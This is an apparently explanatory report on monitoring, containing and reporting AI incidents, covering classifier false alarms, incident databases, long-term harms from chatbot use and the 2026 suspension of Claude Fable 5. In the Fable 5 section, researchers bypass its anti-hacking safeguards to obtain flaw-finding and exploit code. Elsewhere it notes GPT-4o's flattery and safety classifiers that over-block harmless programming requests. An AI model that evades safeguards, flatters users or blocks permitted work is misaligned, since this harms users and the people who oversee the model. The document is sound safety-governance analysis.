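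Checking responses one at a time also misses context. A question about how much of a painkiller is safe to take looks ordinary unless you know that the same person wrote about wanting to die the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could affect the model's responses to someone for as long as OpenAI keeps it. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

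The next layer is a slower review of flagged cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers run these cases through classifiers that need more computation but do not have to keep up with the conversation. People may then read the most serious ones. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might report an imminent threat to the police. Reviewers can weigh a whole conversation, but they do not see cases that the automatic checks missed.

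Developers also analyse aggregated logs from time to time, which can reveal that a certain kind of reply has become more common since an update, even if each example looks unremarkable. The results come too late for the people already affected. The logs also end with the conversation, so a developer can count the replies that recommended a diet but not the people who followed it. No single company has all the logs, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be scattered among the developer, its cloud provider and the firms that build products on its model.

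User complaints fill some of these gaps because users know what happened next. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

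Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones for other software. A typical monitor raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour, for example, and a fluent but wrong answer doesn't count as a failure. However, only 14.5% of the serious incidents involved invalid output. The rest were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments. The 38.3% therefore mostly concerns faults that machines are good at detecting, and the share for bad answers alone may well be higher. The data are almost three years old, though, and monitors have probably improved.

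Relying on people to report problems also takes time. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor raised the alarm, partly because its alert often included a link to instructions. Users complain only about what they notice and dislike, so they were a poor defence against the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Outside researchers can ask questions that a developer would prefer not to ask, but they usually have to work with public material. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, draws on users' posts and comments. Many people who used ChatGPT for emotional support said they felt less isolated, while commenters worried that it might isolate them further. Such posts can reveal a problem missing from the developer's list of categories, but not how common it is, because people who post about a chatbot are not typical users.

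Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, while the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm and the OECD monitor requires actual harm, so their totals are not comparable. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database contained about 1,200 incidents. These are useful examples, but they leave out nearly all events that nobody considered newsworthy.

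### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a system gives a billion responses, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 9,900 responses and wrongly flags about a million, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

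OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare problem responses to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The developer can require stronger evidence before the classifier flags a response, but the classifier will then miss more real cases. To make half of the flags correct without missing more cases, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

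A second check is usually more practical. Suppose a slower classifier examines only the flagged responses, keeping 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. The table shows the result, assuming a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

| | Flags | Real cases among them | Share that are real | People needed to review them in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 1,010,000 | 9,900 | 1% | 6,300 |
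| After the second check | 19,400 | 9,400 | 48% | 120 |

The second check also makes changes easier to detect. If the number of dangerous responses doubled, flags from the second check would rise by almost half, while flags from the first would rise by only 1%, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

These figures depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If both classifiers mistake crime fiction for real threats, far more than 1% of the first check's false alarms will remain after the second. The developer should measure the second check on text that the first has wrongly flagged.

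Sampling reduces the work further when the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is rather than to help each person affected. Reviewers can read a random 1,000 of the 19,400 remaining flags in about 50 hours and estimate the number of real cases among all 19,400 to within about 600. They learn little from this about the roughly 600 cases that the checks missed. Those are spread among nearly a billion other responses, so a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain none. Reviewers can estimate the misses better by running known bad conversations through the checks and counting how many are flagged.

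Published figures have the same weakness. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of those people would have been flagged in error. OpenAI gave no error rate with the estimate and warned that the figure could change significantly as its methods improved. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Clinicians rating whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

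### Why incident counts do not measure risk

Incident databases have the opposite problem, because they contain too few cases instead of too many flags. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = use × incidents per use × share of incidents that somebody reports

If reports double while use triples, and people are as likely to report as before, the rate of incidents has fallen by a third. A newspaper could truthfully write that reports had doubled, and most readers would conclude that the system had become more dangerous. But if people had become half as likely to report an incident, perhaps because the press had lost interest, the rate would have risen by a third, so the number of reports isn't enough to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

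Incident counts for the most recent months are too low because some reports arrive late. If only 40% of a month's incidents usually reach a database by the end of that month, a steady rate will always seem to have just dropped by 60%. Epidemiologists correct for this with "nowcasting", which in its simplest form means dividing the latest count by the share of reports that usually arrives by then. This works only if the delays stay roughly the same.

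Informal claims from a database can spread quickly. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a blog post by the AI Incident Database called fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study".

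### A public-health scheme with six phases

Health agencies faced similar gaps in their data during the COVID-19 pandemic and still had to act. They often classified the state of an outbreak instead of waiting for an exact rate. Abraham and colleagues propose to do the same for each type of AI incident, using six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
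2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents are sporadic, and their rate is very low for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** The rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to reduce it have not worked.
5. **Endemic and mitigated.** Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
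6. **Rare and mitigated.** Controls work well, and incidents are infrequent and minor.

Each phase may need a different response. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but send investigators when one is expanding. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working.

The researchers tested whether statistical models could identify the phase from the AI Incident Database. They chose self-driving cars because they could check the answer against reports required by California. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and the miles they drive each year. The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents.

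The models corrected the counts for delays, used mileage where it was available, and looked for shifts in the level and trend of incidents. The results bore almost no relation to California's records. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not help much. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, though its dates span 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

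Press attention can make risk appear to rise when it is falling. When the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but risk seemed to rise in the incident database because the suspension was widely reported.

The models also lacked a reliable measure of use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage data, the number of incidents was flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be chance (p = 0.27), but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage data. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that the models are inadequate alone and that experts should decide on the phase, using the models as one source of evidence.

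The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it is, because California's records include minor collisions that no journalist would cover. A database of newsworthy cases might track serious harm better than it tracks minor collisions. The evidence that experts would do better is also thin. The researchers read the reports themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew what had happened when they identified three turning points, including Cruise's arrival and departure. They also assumed that developers rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on mileage. That may be reasonable for cars, but it would be a dangerous assumption for chatbots, because one bad update can make them worse overnight.

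There are no official records to compare for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use by counting bookmarks of eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. After these adjustments, the level of risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers classified deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated.

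The jump persisted when they varied the settings of their models, but the label is less certain. Their six-phase rules put that period in "endemic and mitigated", which they overrode because nobody had shown that any measure had lastingly reduced the risk. That reason is sensible, but it means their judgment, not the data, determined whether regulators should be worried. GitHub bookmarks are also a very rough guide to how many deepfakes people make.

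The developer of a hosted chatbot knows exactly how many conversations take place. If it published that number every month, along with the number of complaints in each category, outsiders could calculate the rate of each kind of complaint per conversation. Publishing these numbers would cost the company almost nothing.

### Effects that no single conversation reveals

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that appear or grow only with prolonged use, including emotional dependence, loss of skills and gradual changes in belief. Logs are poor evidence of these effects. If a heavy user suddenly stops, the developer cannot tell from them whether that person has recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital.

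Repeated surveys of the same people can track how they change. Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot caused the change, and linked health data can reveal effects too rare for surveys or trials to detect. Developers were late to start this research. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two studies published in 2025.

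Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They first checked each conversation for broad themes, such as loneliness, and ran narrower checks only if they found a relevant one. They also surveyed 4,076 users. Most users they studied used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, but a small group of heavy users, which an average over all users would have hidden, accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

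The MIT and OpenAI researchers also ran a trial, which provides the best experimental evidence so far. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less, even after adjusting for each person's starting levels on these measures.

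The trial does not prove that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not the time spent, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly among participants overall, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

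The comparison between voice and text is also hard to interpret. For a given amount of time, people who used a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voice versions led people to spend more time, up to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so holding time constant removed part of the effect of voice.

A month may be too short to detect dependence on AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment with ChatGPT and three other assistants. Participants had reported no measurable increase in dependence during the experiment. At the follow-up, the researchers measured problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. It was higher among people who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, such as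 escape or company. What they used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and using it to manage feelings was the warning sign.

If that is right, developers who monitor hours of use are tracking the wrong thing. But the study is small, and it measured problematic use only once, so it cannot show that anyone got worse. Its questionnaire for problematic use also covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself emotional use, so some link between the two was almost guaranteed.

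Larger surveys have found conflicting results on whether frequent AI use is linked to depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. *Beyond Frequency* found no link between depressive symptoms and how often Chinese university students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the difference was larger for those who used it for programming or help with writing. Neither result shows whether AI use makes people depressed or depressed people use AI more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. These users chose an app designed for companionship, so the result may not apply to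 ChatGPT.

Severe harm is rarer, and surveys and trials of this size are almost useless for studying it. Suppose one user in 10,000 is admitted to hospital with psychosis each year, and a chatbot raises that risk by 20%. In a year-long trial of 981 people, researchers would expect about 0.1 admissions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need about 4.3 million people in each group, and only existing health records cover that many.

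With users' consent, a trusted body could link their chatbot usage records to their hospital records, remove the names and compare admission rates between heavy and lighter users. Heavy users may have been more likely to fall ill anyway, so the evidence would be stronger if the developer had kept a random group of users on an older version.

Psychiatry is still far from systematically tracking how chatbots affect patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study in a German clinic, reports that there are few estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health. As a simple first step, clinicians could ask patients which chatbots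 they use, how often and for what, as the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests. If they recorded the answers in a standard form, researchers could at least count how many of these patients use chatbots and for what purposes.

### Privacy

Better monitoring usually means examining users' messages more closely, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of these conversations when it explained why it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Monitoring can also backfire, because someone who fears that a stranger will read a message about suicide may not send it, and then the chatbot cannot direct them to help.

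One response is to analyze the conversations automatically, without anyone reading them. Phang and colleagues did this in their analysis of ChatGPT use, storing the categories assigned by classifiers but not the text. This protects users from curious employees. But to follow users over time, the researchers had to attach the categories to internal user identifiers, and a record that an account belongs to a lonely or dependent person is sensitive even without the text. The researchers also could not check whether the classifiers had labeled these conversations correctly, because nobody read them. They had validated the classifiers on a small set of internal examples. A larger set from volunteers would help, although people who agree to share their conversations may write differently from those who refuse.

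Aggregation means publishing totals instead of individual records. It protects people in large groups well, but people in small groups much less. If a company's dashboard shows that 3 of its 40 employees had conversations about self-harm, and the number falls to 2 in the week after one person leaves, everyone in the office can guess that this person was one of the three. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had aggregated data or replaced names with codes.

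Developers can make this harder by withholding totals for small groups and adding a little random noise to the rest. Noise of about ten either way hardly changes a total of 10,000, but it hides whether any one person is included. The same noise makes a total of five useless, so this method suits common behaviours better than rare ones.

Outside researchers can work under the same limits. They could write their analysis, have it run on the developer's computers and receive only totals that someone has checked for privacy. This would let them test a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% with their own classifier without seeing any conversations. The MIT researchers got their access through a partnership with OpenAI, whose employees co-authored both studies. For a more independent check, a body outside the company should choose the researchers, and the company should have no veto over what they publish.

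A developer cannot use totals to help a person in immediate danger, because totals don't identify individuals. To help, the developer has to act on individual conversations, and it should tell users in advance which kinds of messages a person may read.

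## Containing an incident

When monitoring reveals a fault, the developer usually has to limit the harm before anyone understands the cause. Most quick measures either leave part of the fault in place or take something away from people who were using the system safely.

### From the first report to full service

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot told a parent to give a child several times the safe dose of a painkiller, a day after the developer updated the model. The developer first has to confirm the fault, because a model's replies vary and a single bad answer could be a one-off. The team can ask the new and old versions similar questions, 400 times each. If the new version gets the dose wrong 12 times and the old one never does, the fault is real and the update probably caused it.

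Next, the team uses the logs to estimate who is exposed. If about 1,300 parents a day ask such questions, an error rate of 3% means about 40 dangerous answers a day. The logs may not show who is asking through other companies' apps, which could include a children's health service, so the team also has to find out which of those apps use the new version.

How long the team can spend checking for a fault before acting depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose that after the first report the team sees a one-in-four chance that the fault is real, and that checking will take 12 hours. If the team waits, the chatbot will give 20 dangerous answers if the fault is real, which makes the expected number 5. Switching off answers about doses for those 12 hours would send about 650 parents to the packaging or a pharmacist. An overdose can do permanent damage, so the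 team should switch off these answers first and confirm the fault afterwards. If the chatbot were getting film release dates wrong, the team could finish checking first.

The team should save the exact version of the model, its instructions, the filter settings and the affected conversations before changing anything else. A hasty rollback can destroy the only copy that reproduces the fault, and routine deletion can remove the conversations. The developer also needs these records to warn the parents who already have the wrong dose.

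The repair may take weeks if the developer has to retrain the model and check that the new training hasn't caused other faults. A repaired model is in effect a new version, so the developer should release it in stages too.

### "Deployment Corrections"

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave an early account of how an AI developer could organise its response to an incident. They focused mainly on catastrophic risks and borrowed a four-part process from cybersecurity, in which a team prepares, monitors, acts and then recovers. They used "deployment corrections" to mean restrictions on a model already in use. A developer can restrict who uses the model, how much they use it, what it can do or what they use it for, or shut it down.

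The paper distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the developer can close the account. If the design is already circulating, it is too late to contain that case, but the developer can still stop others from doing the same by restricting the model to a short list of approved customers until a remedy is ready.

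Most of the advice concerns what to do before anything goes wrong. The developer should decide which findings trigger which restriction, and who may order it. It should also agree with customers whose work affects safety on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing the right to restrict a model into contracts, so that a developer does not restore a dangerous model too early to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

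One paper describes an invented scenario in which a model begins to give answers unrelated to the questions. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. The fault continues for those customers. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack, the chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down without further permission. The paper compares this shared authority to the cord on Toyota's production line that any worker can pull. It also cites Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who thought preparation had helped his company get past bureaucratic obstacles when it repaired Bing.

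Automatic triggers can raise false alarms, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as a filter, and a high one for a shutdown. They also expect shutdowns to become harder over time. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before other companies had built much on either.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list of restrictions and stressed that they depend on set thresholds and continuous logging. Developers have since adopted several of these ideas, though not necessarily because of the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their models' riskiest hacking functions for approved organisations. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could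 investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic did not announce a round-the-clock team to monitor its main channels for reports of bypass attempts until after the government had forced Fable 5 off the market. At that point, it also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Without one, a developer can hardly set a threshold that its government will recognise.

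### Comparing the responses

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the developer has prepared the measure in advance.

| Response | Speed | What it leaves unfixed | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | The behaviour the model has learned | Users whose ordinary requests the new wording disturbs | The model ignores the wording or overreacts to it |
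| Added filters | Hours to adjust an old filter, days or weeks to train a new one | The model behind the filter | Users whose harmless requests it blocks | People find wordings that the filter misses |
| A disabled feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | The same fault in other features | Everyone who relied on the feature | The feature was not the cause |
| Limits on users or volume | Minutes to hours | The fault, for anyone who still has access | Excluded users and heavy users | Attackers open new accounts, or the developer cannot tell whom to exclude |
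| Rollback | Minutes to a day or more | Harm already done, and faults the old version shares | Users who lose the new version's improvements | The old version no longer works with newer tools or data |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Harm already done, and copies outside the developer's control | All users and the organisations that depend on them | People move to a less safe substitute |

A developer can often use a fast, partial fix while it prepares a slow, complete one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the night before it began rolling the model back.

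In the painkiller example, the model gives 40 dangerous answers a day. If the developer only rolls the model back, and that takes 30 hours, the model gives 50 dangerous answers in that time. If the developer also changes the instructions after 6 hours, and this patch stops 70% of the cases, the total falls to 22, with 10 in the first 6 hours and 12 instead of 40 in the remaining 24.

The patch is worth applying unless it delays the rollback by more than 56 hours, by which time the total is back to 50 cases. Such a delay is quite possible, because complaints drop, the team has been up all night, and 12 cases a day looks like success after 40 the day before. The developer should set the time of the rollback before applying the patch.

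It should also measure the patch's effect. If the 400 test questions now produce 4 wrong doses instead of 12, that is consistent with a 70% reduction, but with so few wrong doses the true reduction could easily be 40% or 85%.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic containment measure so far was one the developer thought unnecessary. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which was Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards against hacking. The most important safeguards were classifiers that blocked risky requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless work.

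Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and stressed that other companies' models worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

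Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

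The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. They were offline by about 10 p.m., while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

#### The government's grounds

Reuters reported that Lutnick saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). He apparently gave no evidence for this. Bloomberg, which also obtained his letter, reported that he cited the relevant laws without explaining why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

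David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller account the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

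There was a reasonable argument for this. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models' hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was acceptable only because of its safeguards. A credible tester had got past them within days, and by the government's account, the company would not even pause. Officials also trusted Anthropic less by then. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

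Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. This claim remains unproven, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

#### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it had seen showed minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the release, testers from the American and British governments and from private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

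Anthropic also said, as it had when it released Fable 5, that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

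More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

#### The return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for organisations on an approved list. He withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later through other companies' cloud platforms. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days before losing access for more than 18.

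Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When this happens, Fable 5's users get a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier makes this mistake, so the tradeoff is hard to judge. For illustration, if programmers sent 10 million requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 200, it would interrupt 50,000 more harmless requests a day.

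*Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that some users thought the model performed worse within days of its return. The extra blocking could explain part of that, although such impressions are weak evidence.

### Could a narrower restriction have worked?

That evening, Anthropic had no way to block only the users the order covered. It already barred access from China, but a user's location does not reveal their nationality. A French engineer in Ohio, for example, connects from the same office as her American colleagues. Companies could have checked their own employees' nationalities, but surely not within hours.

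Restricting access by organisation was technically possible, at least for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen its users individually. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees, so nobody had to check nationalities. He could have written the first order the same way, with a shorter list if he distrusted Anthropic's additions. For Fable 5, a list would have helped large business customers but not the general public.

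Restricting what the model could be used for would have fitted the problem better, because the government was worried about hacking and most people use a chatbot for other things. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request about computer security to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. But it would have needed a classifier to recognise those requests, and officials had just seen one fail. The order also ruled this out, because it covered all use of the model by foreign nationals.

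The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before its general release (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Restricting a model at this stage is much less disruptive than recalling it later, because nobody relies on it yet.

### What evidence justifies a recall?

Anthropic answers by comparing the bypassed model with what attackers already have. In later tests, it found that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. One of these was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls could not keep from Chinese users. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit an attacker who knew only this technique.

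The tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from them, though it says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. A demonstration also shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. On 12 June officials could not know whether somebody would extend the bypass to more dangerous work, such as an attack on a power grid, which would be harder to undo than the suspension of a subscription.

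After the suspension Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two criteria. Anthropic also called the technique relatively simple, intending to reassure, but a simple technique can be worse than a difficult one by the last two criteria. The scale is useful because people have to argue about each criterion separately.

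A government can reasonably impose a short pause on thin evidence if the possible harm is severe and irreversible. It should then show its evidence to the developer, set a review date and say what would end the pause. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to issue the order, since its rules do not cover remote access to software. The evidence now public supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass could do, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have paused the model voluntarily for a day or two. Doing so might have spared its users the other 17 days.

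### What users lost

Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). He may well be right, but few of them can have come to depend on a model that was four days old, and they could go back to Opus 4.8.

The switch was not automatic for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool and customer service that called either model and check what each did when the model was unavailable. Some software automatically moves to a supplier's newest model, so a company could have started relying on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to.

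Security teams probably lost more. The measure was meant to protect computer systems, but it also slowed the people repairing them. Approved partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other partners waited longer.

The same order issued a year after release would have done far more damage, because organisations would have needed working backups and many people would have grown attached to the model.

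### When the weights are public

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because every request went to computers that it or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because each downloaded copy runs on its owner's machine without contacting the developer. O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. If somebody steals or leaks the weights of a hosted model, its developer can't switch off those copies either.

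The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. This works for people who want the fault fixed and hear about the new version, but the developer often doesn't know who they are. Others will keep the old file because they want the fault.

A website that distributes an open model's weights can take them down or add a warning, which at least reduces new downloads. Companies that run open models for paying customers control those copies, so they can add filters, limit accounts or replace the model. If 90% of a model's use went through such companies, and they all installed a correction within two days, accidental harm, such as wrong doses, would fall by about 90%. Deliberate misuse might hardly fall, because the attackers would move to private copies.

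An organisation that runs its own copy of the model can put a filter in front of it and cut off its access to email, files or payments until the organisation has installed the correction.

Defenders can use the public weights too. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a company's hosted model. The company withdraws its model, obtains a copy of the leaked one, trains its filters against the attacks and restores service. Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 likewise led Mozilla to fix a flaw in Firefox.

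The best time to contain a fault in an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights. The developer can first offer the model as a hosted service, which it can still roll back, and wait until real use stops producing serious surprises. Z.ai waited 11 days before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. With heavy public use, that would have been long enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but not a harm that takes a month to appear.

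## Reporting and investigating incidents

A developer that has contained a fault has protected its own users, but other people may still be at risk, and they can act only if somebody tells them about it. For example, a hospital may be using the faulty version through another company's app, or a rival developer may be about to train the same fault into its own model.

### What reports are for

An incident report can warn people who are still at risk, help investigators find the cause, stop others from repeating the mistake, and give regulators and courts the facts they need to hold someone responsible. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on incident reporting, includes accountability and early detection of risks among its aims.

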